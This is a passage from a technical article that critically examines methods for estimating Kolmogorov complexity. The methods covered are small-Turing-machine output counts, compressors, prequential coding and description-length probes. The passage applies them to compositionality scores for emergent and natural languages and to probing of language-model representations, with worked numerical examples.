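| 7 bits | – | 0.94 |

The agreement therefore also holds among strings of the same length, and it is closer for the larger machines. Individual strings can still change rank considerably. Among the ten groups of 5-bit strings, the group containing 00110 is second simplest in D(3), seventh in D(4) and ninth in D(5).

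Some of this agreement is built in, because every four-state machine is also a five-state machine that never enters its fifth state. Soler-Toscano and colleagues consider the overlap negligible, since there are over 2,000 times as many five-state machines and the four-state machines print fewer than 2% of the strings in D(5). But each four-state machine has many copies among the five-state machines. A machine can't reach its fifth state if none of the eight instructions for the other four states leads there, and this is true of a share

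$$\left(\tfrac{18}{22}\right)^8 \approx 0.20$$

of all five-state machines. A fifth of the larger set thus repeats the smaller set exactly, with 484 copies of each machine. As a result, no string can be more than about 2.3 bits more complex in D(5) than in D(4), whatever the remaining machines do.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues also compared the complexities in bits:

| | Largest difference | Largest difference in the most frequent quarter |
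|---|---|---|
| D(2) and D(3) | 4.09 | 0.39 |
| D(3) and D(4) | 4.10 | 2.33 |
| D(4) and D(5) | 5.02 | 2.80 |

They read the largest differences as estimates of the constant in the invariance theorem, and suggest that a translator between two of these distributions might need only 4 bits. But the constant has to hold for every string, and this comparison covers at most 1,832 strings, none longer than 16 bits. The differences also don't shrink as the machines grow. And 4 bits is a large difference for strings this short. The difference of 4.09 bits comes from strings such as 000, whose complexity falls from 10.6 bits to 6.5.

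### Agreement with other kinds of machine

A stricter test compares Turing machines with systems built differently, such as cellular automata and tag systems. A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at once, each according to its neighbours. A tag system repeatedly deletes a few symbols from the front of a string and appends others that depend on what it deleted.

*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* compares string rankings from 4,096 two-state Turing machines and the 256 simplest cellular automata, after grouping strings by symmetry. The rank correlation is 1 for strings of 2 and 3 bits, falls to 0.44 at 6 bits and is about 0.8 from 9 bits on. But the comparisons for longer strings include very few of the groups. At 12 bits, the correlation is based on 11 of the 1,056 groups.

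In a larger experiment, Zenil and Delahaye (2009), in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World*, took 2,000 machines of each of the three kinds, ran them for 100 steps and counted all the substrings of a given length in their outputs. The rank correlations were much lower:

| Length | Turing machines and automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
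| 5 bits | 0.24 or 0.30 | 0.07 or 0.18 | 0.18 or 0.02 |
| 6 bits | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 7 bits | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0 |

The 5-bit row has two values in each column because the published table gives different figures for the same pair of machine kinds, depending on which is listed first. At least one of the two values in each column must be wrong.

Agreement is strong between Turing machines of different sizes, but the evidence for agreement across different kinds of machine is weak. Later papers describe these results more favourably. Soler-Toscano and colleagues cite the 2009 experiment as showing "an important agreement in distribution", and quote Gregory Chaitin's verdict that most reasonable formalisms give consistent measures for short strings. Zenil likewise writes that radical changes to the model produce very similar ranks, especially among frequent strings. The distributions may well have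 similar shapes, with a few very common strings and a long tail of rare ones, but the correlations in the table don't show that the strings come in the same order. The test was rough, because the samples were small and the machines didn't have to halt. Not grouping strings by symmetry probably lowered the correlations as well.

### Compressors as estimates of K

The usual way to estimate K(x) is to compress x with a program such as gzip. The length of the compressed file plus the length of the decompressor is an upper bound on K(x). This doesn't work for short strings, because the overhead of the file format outweighs any savings. *Algorithmic complexity for psychology* (2014) puts the limit at about 100 symbols and notes that the choice of compressor is crucial below that length. In Zenil's comparison, lossless compressors sort the 12-bit strings into 2 to 4 clusters, while the Turing machine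 counts distinguish 36 groups. For longer strings, he reports rank correlations close to 1 between the two methods.

Zenil thinks that compressors give poor estimates of K even for long strings, because common ones detect only repetition. They cannot distinguish the digits of π, or the whole numbers written one after another, from random strings, although a short program prints either. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, accepts that we never know how close a compressed length is to K, but assumes that natural data contain few such constructions. If a good compressor finds most of the regularities in the data, the compressed length is not far above K.

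Vitányi's assumption seems reasonable for activations from a trained network, but it is hard to check. It probably fails for the synthetic representations that Elmoznino and colleagues built from lookup tables. Computers usually produce "random" numbers with a short deterministic program and a starting value. The shortest program for one of those representations could use the same generator. Such a program would be far shorter than the 183,000 bits that the formulas give for the default case, though no ordinary compressor would find it.

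### Vitányi's objections and the replies

Vitányi calls the Turing machine method "only suggestive" and says that nobody can prove it correct as it stands. His main objection is to the size of the constant in the coding theorem. He expects it to be far above 100 bits because the program that decodes the codewords is complicated, whereas the experiments deal with complexities of around 20 bits or less. The theorem only limits the error, which can differ between strings. An error of 40 bits for one string and 90 for another would be enough to reverse almost any order in Delahaye and Zenil's tables. They had argued that the constant is common to all values and so shouldn't affect their order. In a later, more modest reply, Zenil lists control of the constant and the robustness of the rankings among the things the method doesn't claim to prove, and presents the experiments as a way of testing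 them. He adds that compressors face the same problem.

One of Vitányi's examples, like the machine that reads its programs in unary, is universal but doesn't satisfy the invariance theorem. It accepts only programs written twice in a row, which doubles every complexity. Zenil replies that such machines are artificial, and that nobody knows whether natural models of computation ever behave like this. This particular example doesn't change compositionality scores, because doubling both K(Z) and K(Z|W) leaves their ratio the same.

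A third objection is that the probabilities in one published formula sum to infinity instead of at most 1. This doesn't affect D(n), whose values sum to 1 because Delahaye and Zenil divide by the number of halting machines.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover the experiments, because it is about random programs for one universal machine, while D(n) gives equal weight to all machines with n states. *Correspondence and Independence* states that D(n) is guaranteed to approach m(s), but the results so far don't look like convergence. The complexity of the string 1 rises from 1 bit in D(1) to 1.61, 2.00, 2.29 and 2.51 bits in D(2) through D(5). A machine prints this string only if its first instruction writes a 1 and halts, which is true of 1/(4n + 2) of the machines. Unless the share of machines that halt falls just as fast, the complexity of this string will grow without limit. From one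 state to four, the share that print 1 fell by two thirds, while the share that halt fell only from 33% to 27%.

### From short strings to scores

The method covers every string only up to a length of 11 bits. The four signals of the toy language in the last section take 8 bits, so they fit, but a single row of 30 activations at 8 bits each takes 240 bits.

For longer strings, Zenil and his colleagues cut the string into blocks and add up the complexity of each different block plus the logarithm of the number of times it occurs. Zenil calls the result a candidate upper bound on the complexity. It can be far too low for a table the size of a representation, because the formula ignores the order of the blocks. The random vectors in our first ranking example consist of 2,400,000 coin tosses, or 200,000 blocks of 12 bits. There are only 4,096 different blocks and each adds at most about 50 bits,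 so the total is at most about 200,000 bits, a twelfth of the true complexity.

The method also gives no conditional complexities, because every machine starts on a blank tape. To estimate K(Z|W), we would have to write W on the tape and run all the machines again, once for each set of sentences.

Even if we had these values, agreement on the order of complexities wouldn't be enough, because a score is a ratio. The published tables contain a small example. The strings 0, 00, 000 and 0000 come in the same order in D(3), D(4) and D(5), so the rank correlation between these distributions is exactly 1 for these strings. We can divide the complexity of 00 by that of 0, and the complexity of 0000 by that of 000:

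| | K(00)/K(0) | K(0000)/K(000) |
|---|---|---|
| D(3) | 1.65 | 1.55 |
| D(4) | 1.44 | 1.51 |
| D(5) | 1.32 | 1.47 |

The first ratio is larger than the second in D(3) but smaller in the other two distributions. Neither ratio is a compositionality score, but compositionality scores could reverse order in the same way.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues also suggest subtracting a constant from every complexity, because their values for short strings are higher than the strings' lengths. This preserves the order of the strings but, like the shared overheads in earlier sections, can change the order of the ratios. If we subtract 2 bits from every complexity in D(5), the first ratio becomes 2.58 and the second 1.75, so the first is larger again.

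## Emergent and natural languages scored with neural networks

We can use a neural network to get a rough estimate of K(Z|W) for a table with thousands of rows, where counting the outputs of small Turing machines doesn't work. We train the network to predict each row of Z from the corresponding sentence and count the bits needed to correct its predictions. The network and its training procedure serve as the reference machine. Elmoznino and colleagues used this method to score both languages that artificial agents had developed in a game and image captions in several natural languages.

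### Prequential coding

The most direct way to use a network would be a two-part code, consisting of the trained network's weights followed by the corrections. This rarely works for small data sets, because networks have so many weights. Elmoznino and colleagues used a small network for the agents' languages, with two hidden layers of 256 units and about 103,000 weights. At 16 bits each, these weights would take 1.65 million bits, while the table they help to describe has a complexity of 384 bits by the researchers' formula.

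Prequential coding avoids writing down the weights. Imagine a sender who has Z and a receiver who doesn't. Both have the sentences, the same untrained network, the same training program and the same random seed. They proceed as follows:

1. The sender transmits the first row of Z without compression.
2. Sender and receiver each train the network on all the rows that the receiver has so far.
3. The trained network assigns a probability to every possible next row, given that row's sentence. The sender transmits the actual row by arithmetic coding.
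4. The receiver decodes the row and adds it to the others, and both return to step 2 until Z is complete.

At the end the receiver has all of Z and can train the final network on it, so the sender never transmits a single weight. The prequential code length is the total number of bits sent:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{i-1}(z_i|w_i),$$

where $p_{i-1}$ stands for the predictions of the network after training on the first i − 1 rows.

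The predictions usually improve with more rows, so a plot of the bits per row slopes downwards. Elmoznino and colleagues divide the area under this curve into two parts. The first is the number of rows multiplied by the bits for the last row, which they take as the number of bits needed to correct the final network's errors, K(Z|W,f). They count the rest as the complexity of the semantics, K(f), so a semantics that the network can learn from a few examples counts as simple.

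### Eight meanings and three learners

We can do the arithmetic by hand if we replace the network with something much simpler. We use the compositional and holistic toy languages from the section on grammars, and let Z consist of the four meanings, each occurring twice. Each meaning takes two bits, one for shape and one for colour, so we can set K(Z) to 16 bits.

Our first learner, the letter learner, predicts the shape from the first letter of the signal and the colour from the second. If a letter has occurred n times in a position, k of them with a particular shape or colour, the learner gives that shape or colour a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) the next time the letter occurs there.

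For the first item, both letters are new, so shape and colour take one bit each. The second signal in the compositional language is ba. The b is new in first position, so the shape takes another bit. But an a in second position has already occurred once with red, so red now has probability 2/3 and takes only 0.58 bits.

| Meaning | Compositional signal | Bits | Holistic signal | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
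| Red square | aa | 2.00 | aa | 2.00 |
| Red circle | ba | 1.58 | bb | 2.00 |
| Blue square | ab | 1.58 | ab | 2.17 |
| Blue circle | bb | 1.17 | ba | 2.17 |
| Red square | aa | 0.83 | aa | 1.42 |
| Red circle | ba | 0.74 | bb | 1.42 |
| Blue square | ab | 0.74 | ab | 1.64 |
| Blue circle | bb | 0.64 | ba | 1.64 |
| Total | | 9.29 | | 14.46 |

Dividing 16 by these totals gives scores of 1.72 and 1.11, which is the order we would expect.

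A match learner predicts the shape in the same way, but it predicts the colour from whether the two letters of the signal match. In the holistic language, matching letters always mean red. The two languages' totals swap exactly, so the holistic language scores higher. A signal learner treats each signal as an indivisible unit and gives each of the four meanings a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4). It needs 13.29 bits for either language.

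| | Compositional language | Holistic language |
|---|---|---|
| Letter learner | 1.72 | 1.11 |
| Match learner | 1.11 | 1.72 |
| Signal learner | 1.20 | 1.20 |

These learners' code lengths differ even with more data. If each meaning occurs 100 times, the holistic language takes 70 bits with the signal learner and 422 with the letter learner, which never learns the rule for colour and uses about one bit for each of the 400 colours. The invariance theorem doesn't limit such differences, because none of the three learners is a universal machine.

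A neural network with two hidden layers can learn either rule for colour if it gets enough examples, so the wrong rule will eventually stop adding to the description length. But the network may need more examples for one rule than for the other, and with a small data set that difference can determine the score.

### The training procedure as part of the machine

A universal machine turns a program into a table. Similarly, in prequential coding, the network, its training settings and the row order together turn the transmitted bits into Z, so changing any of them can change the code length.

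Retraining after every row is slow, so Elmoznino and colleagues retrained their network after each chunk of 50 rows in the agent experiment. Chunking can affect the comparison between languages. If we update the letter learner only after every four items, the total for the compositional language rises from 9.29 to 11.32 bits, while that for the holistic language falls from 14.46 to 13.66. The gap shrinks by more than half. The order of the rows also starts to matter. With the four red items first, the compositional language takes 13.66 bits instead of 11.32.

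The receiver also needs the program that builds and trains the network. Elmoznino and colleagues present the prequential length as an upper bound on the joint complexity of the data and the model. Strictly speaking, we have to add the length of the learner's program, |T|, to get an upper bound:

$$K(Z|W) \le L + |T| + \text{a small constant}.$$

They regard the encoded rows as the main part of the total. That is reasonable for a large table, but 384 bits is only 48 characters, and nobody could write a neural network and its training procedure in 48 characters of an ordinary programming language. If we counted the bits needed to specify the learner, ignoring the sentences and listing the objects would give a shorter description, and every language in the agent experiment would score about 1.

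Leaving out the learner amounts to choosing a machine that has the learner as a built-in instruction. This isn't obviously unfair, since the instruction wasn't made for any of the languages. If two languages have the same K(Z), adding |T| to both denominators can't reverse their order. It can only bring their scores closer together, until listing the objects takes fewer bits than using the learner for both languages and the scores tie.

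Early stopping also requires uncounted bits. Elmoznino and colleagues set aside 400 of the 3,200 pairs of sentences and objects as a validation set to decide when to stop each round of training. To stop at the same points, the receiver would need either those 400 pairs or the stopping times. The remaining 2,800 pairs require about 55 rounds of training, so sending the stopping times at 8 bits each would take 440 bits, again more than all of K(Z).

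### Languages from a reference game

For the agent experiment, Elmoznino and colleagues used the code that Yi Ren and colleagues published with *Compositional languages emerge in a neural iterated learning model* (2020). Two neural networks play a reference game in which a speaker describes an object in a short sentence and a listener must use the sentence to pick out the object. The networks start without a shared language and develop one through reinforcement learning.

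The objects have two attributes with eight possible values each, so there are 64 objects. A sentence has two words from a vocabulary of eight, so there are also 64 possible sentences, just enough for each object to have its own. In ordinary training, the same two agents play throughout. With iterated learning, new agents replace the old ones from time to time and first learn from sentences their predecessors produced, much like the generations of learners in Kirby's models.

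Over five random seeds, the languages from ordinary training scored 1 and those from iterated learning scored higher. This agrees with the theory that passing a language on to new learners makes it more compositional.

The numerator comes from a formula. Identifying one object out of a set O takes $\log_2|O|$ bits, so for all the objects Elmoznino and colleagues set

$$K(Z) = |O|\log_2|O| = 64 \times 6 = 384 \text{ bits}.$$

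This is the number of bits needed to name 64 objects when each could be any of the 64. A list that contains every object once is less complex. In random order it takes only $\log_2(64!)$, or about 296 bits, and in numerical order a short loop can print it. Both kinds of training use the same numerator, so this choice changes their scores but can't change their ranking.

We can convert the scores into bits. A score of 1 means that the network needed 384 bits for the objects even with the sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues plot the score for iterated learning without giving its value in the text, but for any score s the margin over ordinary training is 384(1 − 1/s) bits:

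| Score with iterated learning | K(Z\|W) (bits) | Margin (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 349 | 35 |
| 1.25 | 307 | 77 |
| 1.5 | 256 | 128 |
| 2 | 192 | 192 |
| 4 | 96 | 288 |

The order is guaranteed to stay the same on another machine only if this margin is more than twice the translation constant. For a score of 2, the constant would have to be below 96 bits. The margin is always below 384 bits, so a constant of 192 bits removes the guarantee for any score. Tromp's bound for lambda calculus and combinatory logic, two very similar languages, is 617 bits.

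Even a fully compositional language of this size is not guaranteed to score as more compositional than an arbitrary one on every reference machine. Describing the compositional language takes two lists that match eight words with eight values, and one more bit for the order of the attributes, or 31.6 bits in all. Describing an arbitrary language with one sentence per object takes 296 bits. The gap of about 264 bits guarantees the same ranking on two machines only if the complexities they assign to any language differ by at most 132 bits.

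The scale is also a problem because the formula counts each object once, but the network encoded objects from a set of 3,200 pairs, with 50 sentences per object. The appendix that describes the calculation doesn't explain how to convert one count into the other, and the score depends on the conversion. If we divided 384 by the total code length, no language could score more than 1.28, because the first chunk of 50 objects would take 300 bits at 6 bits each. If we instead counted all 2,800 encoded objects in the numerator, K(Z) would be 16,800 bits. An arbitrary language whose table takes 296 bits would have a true score of about 57, because the table is needed only once.

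Prequential coding may also favour iterated learning. Each new generation of agents has to learn the language from a limited number of examples, so the languages that last are those that neural networks learn quickly, and prequential coding gives these languages high scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence that iterated learning makes languages easier for networks to learn, but weaker evidence that another coding scheme, such as a grammar code, would rank the languages the same way.

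### Ordering bounds and ordering values

If we count the learner as part of the machine, the prequential length is an upper bound on K(Z|W). When K(Z) is known, dividing it by this upper bound gives a lower bound on the score. The true score could be much higher, because the language may have a regularity that the network didn't find.

A ranking of lower bounds doesn't have to match the ranking of the true scores. Suppose two languages describe the same 384-bit table:

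| | K(Z\|W) | Network's code length | True score | Estimated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language X | 100 | 250 | 3.84 | 1.54 |
| Language Y | 150 | 200 | 2.56 | 1.92 |

Both estimates are valid lower bounds, but they rank the languages in the wrong order. The network wastes 150 bits on X and 50 on Y, and this 100-bit difference is larger than the true gap of 50 bits. In general, the estimated order is right when the difference in waste is smaller than the gap between the complexities.

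A network may waste different numbers of bits on different languages, even with the same architecture, settings and number of rows, because waste depends on how well the learner suits the language. For example, the letter learner needs 14.46 bits for the holistic language, whereas the match learner needs 9.29, so the letter learner wastes at least 5 bits there. If we compare the same three learners on the compositional language, the letter learner wastes much less, because that language has exactly the structure it is built to detect.

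The score of 1 for ordinary training is the weakest possible bound. A program can always print Z directly without using the sentences, so every language has a true score of at least about 1. An estimate of 1 shows that this network couldn't use the sentences to save bits, not that the language has no structure.

To rule out hidden structure, we would need a lower bound on K(Z|W), which no general method can supply. Most arbitrary mappings have no short program, and *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* adds that a receiver should find them harder to learn for that reason, so we can expect a network's code length to be high when K(Z|W) is high. But the agents' languages come from training, not a random draw, so we can't assume they are typical of arbitrary mappings.

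Elmoznino and colleagues nevertheless consider the absolute values of the score meaningful. This is true of the score as they define it, once we fix a reference machine. An estimated score also depends on the learner and on how often we retrain it, so it has a meaning in bits only for the procedure that produced it. In our example, the compositional language scored 1.72 with the letter learner, 1.41 when we updated the same learner after every four items, 1.20 with the signal learner and 1.11 with the match learner.

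### Captions in natural languages

Elmoznino and colleagues started the second experiment with 414,010 English captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. They chose captions because these tend to use common words and simple sentences. They then translated every caption into French, Spanish, German and Japanese with a 3.3-billion-parameter model.

They represented the meanings with a multilingual sentence model with 278 million parameters, which turns a sentence into a vector of fixed length. Each language's sentences form its $W^L$, and their vectors form its Z. The researchers didn't score English, because the sentence model had probably been trained on far more English than any other language.

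They also didn't estimate K(Z), the numerator of the score. They assumed it was about equal for all the languages, since linguists commonly hold that languages have the same expressive power. This let them compute only the ratios between scores, so they set the score for German to 1. Over three random seeds, the four languages had similar scores, with Japanese slightly above German.

The assumption that K(Z) is the same for every language is doubtful even if the linguists are right. K(Z) is the complexity of the vectors that one model computes, and each language has its own table of vectors. Suppose the model understood no Japanese and gave every Japanese sentence the same vector. A network could learn to predict that vector almost at once, so K(Z|W) would be tiny. If K(Z) were assumed to be the same as for German, Japanese would appear extremely compositional, although its true score would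 be about 1. Poor training data could have a smaller effect of the same kind, making a language's vectors simpler and raising its score. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that the translations and the vectors may both be worse for some languages than others.

For languages this close, the assumption would have to be very accurate. If Japanese scores 2% higher than German, a K(Z) that is 2% lower for Japanese would erase the difference.

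Additive constants are unimportant here because the dataset is so large. Suppose that each vector has 500 numbers, that each number takes 2 bits to correct, and that there are 400,000 sentences. K(Z|W) is then 400 million bits, and a 2% difference is 8 million bits, so the 617-bit difference between Tromp's two languages is negligible.

A different network, however, can change the number of bits needed to encode every sentence. In this illustration, 8 million bits is 20 bits per sentence, or 0.04 bits per number. Under a bell curve, a number takes 0.04 more bits if the typical error is about 3% larger. The two languages would therefore tie if a new network predicted German vectors about 3% more accurately and Japanese vectors no better than before.

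Several other choices could have an effect of this size:

- The tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces that the network reads, determines what the symbols of W are. Japanese is usually written without spaces, so a tokenizer has to find the word boundaries itself. Another tokenizer could divide words into more useful parts in one language and less useful parts in another.
- Another sentence model would produce a different Z. This isn't a change of reference machine, any more than rounding to a different grid was, but the score gives no way to tell which model's vectors are the right meanings.
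- The precision of the vectors affects how large the differences look. If we record every number with 10 more bits, each language in the illustration needs 2 billion more bits, and the lead falls from 2% to about 0.3%. The order stays the same if all the tables have the same size.

The network that measured the code length had the same architecture as the sentence model that produced the vectors. The advantage is that we know some setting of its weights reproduces Z from the sentences without error, but the same setting works for all four languages. On a machine with the complete sentence model as a built-in instruction, K(Z|W) would be a few bits for every language, so it could not be used to compare them.

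The experiment goes part of the way towards such a machine. Elmoznino and colleagues thought that 400,000 captions were too few to learn vectors for so many words, so they kept the sentence model's word vectors and reset only the weights that combine them. They note that, strictly speaking, they estimated the complexity of Z given the word vectors rather than the words.

This resembles the programming language that comes with a library of word vectors, which we excluded earlier to keep the translation constant small. If only a tenth of the sentence model's parameters belong to word vectors, they take about 445 million bits at 16 bits each, which is more than all of K(Z|W) in our illustration. The library may also favor some languages over others. If the stored vectors already contain much of what a language's words contribute to a caption, the network has less to learn, and the language gets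 a higher score.

The chunks were also much coarser than in the agent experiment. Elmoznino and colleagues placed 15 boundaries on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 sentences to the full data set, because prediction errors change fastest when there is little data. About a third of the sentences therefore fall into the last chunk, and a single trained network determines their code length. The result depends heavily on how well the network predicts each language after a few hundred thousand captions, and less on how quickly it learned the first few thousand.

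### Random seeds and later work

Elmoznino and colleagues report results for five random seeds with the agents and three with the captions. Seeds show how much a result varies when one repeats the same procedure. For the other choices, the description of each experiment gives a single setting:

| | Agents' languages | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Two hidden layers of 256 units | Same architecture as the sentence model |
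| Word vectors | Learned from the data | Kept from the sentence model |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Retraining | Every 50 pairs | At 15 boundaries |
| Validation set | 400 pairs | 10,000 sentences |

We therefore can't infer from small error bars across seeds that another reasonable network would give the same order. The researchers list sensitivity to modelling choices as a limitation of their work. The difference between the two kinds of training for the agents may well be large enough to persist with a different network. But a small lead over three seeds on the captions isn't enough to conclude that Japanese is more compositional than German.

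In the lay summary of their 2025 conference paper, Elmoznino and colleagues call the definition "a precise tool to measure compositionality". Some later work uses other definitions or applies the theory to other purposes. In *Defining and quantifying compositional structure*, a blog post for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Elmoznino and Lajoie introduce a new approach, also based on algorithmic information theory, which they hope will help uncover compositional structure in natural data. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* uses Kolmogorov complexity to justify training agents to send compressible messages. The code for the original experiments is public, so other researchers can recompute both sets of scores with their own networks.

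## Changing the network that measures description length

Elmoznino and colleagues used only one network in each experiment, but researchers who study language models have tried several on the same data. They train small networks, called description-length probes, to predict labels from a representation, and measure how many bits it takes to encode the labels using each probe.

### Ten probes on three layers

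Researchers originally judged probes by their accuracy. If a small network trained as a probe can predict a word's part of speech from a layer's activations, the layer presumably encodes parts of speech. But a probe can also memorise its answers. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested for this with control tasks, which give every word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. There is no reason to expect the layers to encode these tags, yet probes can predict them about as accurately as real ones.

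Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with code length, which also measures the effort of learning the tags. They used two codes. One is the prequential code from the last section, with the data split into 11 blocks that end at points between 0.1% and 100% of the total. The other is a variational code, which sends the probe's weights explicitly but saves bits by sending them less precisely. Sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution for the weights, and training finds a new distribution for each weight. The further these distributions diverge from the prior, the more bits the weights take, so a weight that can vary a lot without hurting the predictions needs few bits.

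The labels were about 950,000 part-of-speech tags for English text. The representations were the three layers of ELMo, a language model from 2018. Layer 0 gives a word the same vector in every context, while layers 1 and 2 take the context into account. Voita and Titov tried probes with one or two hidden layers and between 50 and 1,000 units per layer, ten probes in all. The table gives the shortest and longest code lengths in thousands of bits:

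| | Real tags, variational | Real tags, prequential | Random tags, variational | Random tags, prequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 159–163 | 163–173 | 254–336 | 275–438 |
| Layer 1 | 82–85 | 87–96 | 468–648 | 477–790 |
| Layer 2 | 99–103 | 107–116 | 611–875 | 696–1,016 |

For each kind of tag, all ten probes put the layers in the same order with both codes. But with the prequential code, changing the probe changes the description lengths by up to about 10% for real tags and up to 66% for random ones. The order stays the same because a probe that uses extra bits on one layer uses a similar number of extra bits on the others. For real tags, the gap between layers 1 and 2 stays between 19,000 and 24,000 bits.

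Accuracy was worse than code length at telling real tags from random ones. On layer 0, eight of the ten probes predicted the random tags more accurately, although the real tags always had the shorter code. The order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy also changed between random seeds, while the code lengths stayed well apart over five seeds. But on real tags, accuracy, like code length, ranked the three layers in the same order for all ten probes.

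Voita and Titov conclude that the probe's settings don't affect what one learns from code lengths. That holds for the orderings in this experiment, but the ten probes are similar. They are all small, fully connected networks with at least one hidden layer, trained with the same optimizer and initial learning rate.

### Where the two codes disagree

Changing the code is a harder test than changing the size of the probe. Voita and Titov applied both codes to seven tasks, using the trained ELMo and a copy with random weights above layer 0. They report that layer 2 is worse than layer 1 on every task and that the random copy always needs more bits than the trained model. Their own table contains three exceptions, again in thousands of bits:

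| Task | Comparison | Variational | Prequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming types of entity | Layer 1 and layer 2 | 27 and 30 | 27 and 26 |
| Classifying relations | Layer 1 and layer 2 | 8.0 and 8.4 | 8.8 and 8.6 |
| Matching pronouns to nouns | Trained and random layer 2 | 56.8 and 54.3 | 55 and 65 |

The reversals in the first two rows involve small differences. In the last row, the prequential code is about 10,000 bits shorter for the trained layer, while the variational code is 2,500 bits shorter for the random one.

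Neither the variational nor the prequential code is reliably better, so we can't settle the disagreements by discarding one. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which variational codes often gave much looser bounds than prequential ones. But in Voita and Titov's comparison on relations and pronouns, the variational code is shorter for five of the six layers, counting only the trained model, and the two codes' lengths are usually close.

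### More data can change the order

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, kept the probe the same and varied the amount of data. In one experiment, the probe had to recognise handwritten digits from one of three representations: the raw pixels, the last hidden layer of a network trained on colour photographs, or an eight-number summary from a network trained to compress and reconstruct the digits. In the other, it had to predict parts of speech from ELMo's layers. Code lengths are in nats, units of about 1.44 bits:

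| Representation | Small data set | Large data set |
|---|---|---|
| **Digits** | **60 images** | **31,936 images** |
| Photograph network | 123 | 2,165 |
| Raw pixels | 147 | 5,002 |
| Eight-number summary | 94 | 4,898 |
| **Parts of speech** | **461 words** | **474,838 words** |
| ELMo layer 0 | 885 | 92,403 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 1,009 | 52,649 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 1,018 | 65,469 |

In both experiments, the best representation changes as the amount of data grows. A representation that is quick to learn from but ultimately limited has the shorter code at first, but others have shorter codes once there is enough data to learn from them.

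Whitney and colleagues also give a theoretical example, which we can use to see the effect of changing the probe. Each input is a string of d random bits, and its label indicates whether a hidden selection of those bits contains an odd number of ones. The two representations are the input itself and a copy of the label that is wrong with some fixed probability. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, encoding each label from it takes about 0.47 bits. With the raw input, a probe that solves linear equations needs about one bit per label for roughly the first d examples and almost nothing afterwards. For d = 100, the raw input therefore gives a shorter total description after about 213 labels. A linear probe can't learn the rule if it involves two or more bits, so with that probe the noisy copy gives the shorter description however much data we add.

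Whitney and colleagues propose the surplus description length to remove the dependence on data size. It adds up the bits per label above a chosen tolerance until the probe reaches that tolerance. If there isn't enough data to reach it, the method reports a lower bound instead of a misleading value. But the choice of tolerance can also change which representation ranks first. In the example, a tolerance of 0.5 bits gives the noisy copy a surplus of zero and the raw input a surplus of about 50 bits. At 0.4 bits, the raw input's surplus is about 60 bits and the noisy copy's is infinite. The measure also still depends on the probe. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several learning algorithms in future work, but each of their experiments uses one kind of probe.

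### Recent uses of the probe

Recent papers often choose description-length probes for their expected robustness. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses them because ordinary probes' results depend heavily on hyperparameters. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) describes them as more comparable across models and linguistic properties. To compare data sets of different sizes, it divides the length of a uniform code by the prequential length.

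This division doesn't remove the effect of dataset size. In the table above, ELMo's layer 1 falls from 2.19 to 0.11 nats per label as the data grows, so its compression score rises about twentyfold with the same probe and layer.

Studies also divide the data differently. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses up to 40 blocks that grow geometrically, while *TabMF* (2026) uses blocks of 32 rows after a single random shuffle. Such choices can change both the description lengths and the gap between two languages, as we saw with the letter learner.

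*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compares how well probe architectures cope with new kinds of data. Most performed similarly, but linear probes could be much less robust, depending on how they were trained. This is a reason to include a linear probe in a test of code lengths, though the paper doesn't run such a test itself. Voita and Titov's ten probes don't include a linear one.

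### What an optimal code for Transformers leaves open

If different networks give different answers, we can look for a network code as general as Kolmogorov complexity. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that such codes exist for Transformers.

They start with a universal machine T and construct weights that make a Transformer imitate it. Most of the weights act as an interpreter, and a row of extra vectors in front of the input holds a program z. The number of layers limits how long the program can run, and the number of extra vectors limits its memory. The code charges |z| bits for the weights that hold z. For inputs X, labels Y and resource limits R, its shortest description then satisfies

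$$L_R(Y|X) \le \min_f\big[K_{T,R}(f) - \log_2 p(Y|X,f)\big] + c,$$

where f turns inputs into label probabilities and $K_{T,R}(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for f that stays within the limits. The constant c doesn't depend on the data. As the limits grow, the code comes within a constant of the best that any two-part code can do, which is why Shaw and colleagues call it asymptotically optimal. They prove the same for a variational code that ordinary gradient methods can try to minimise.

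The constant still depends on the choice of machine. T can be any universal machine in the theorem, including a self-delimiting version of the one with the table of codewords. Two asymptotically optimal codes can therefore rank a finite list of representations in opposite orders. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that the constant becomes negligible only as the data grows more complex. They recommend flexible priors that don't favour a particular machine, but this criterion is informal and not part of the theorem.

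Common ways of encoding weights don't achieve even this guarantee. In the analysis, without a suitable form of quantization, the bound is a multiple of |z| instead of |z| plus a small term. If the number of extra vectors also doesn't adapt to the program, the bound grows with the memory limit, no matter how simple the function is.

The theorem is also about the shortest description, which training may not find. Shaw and colleagues trained a Transformer to decide whether a string contains an odd number of ones, with the variational code length as its objective. They compared the result with a solution whose weights they had constructed by hand:

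| Starting weights | Bits for weights | Bits for labels | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
| Constructed by hand | 870 | 0 | 100% |

Both networks fit the training data perfectly. Listing the labels takes one bit each, so describing them with the trained network would save bits only if there were more than 2.8 million labels. On a smaller data set, a measurement with this network would fail to detect the rule, although the same architecture and code allow a description about 3,000 times shorter.

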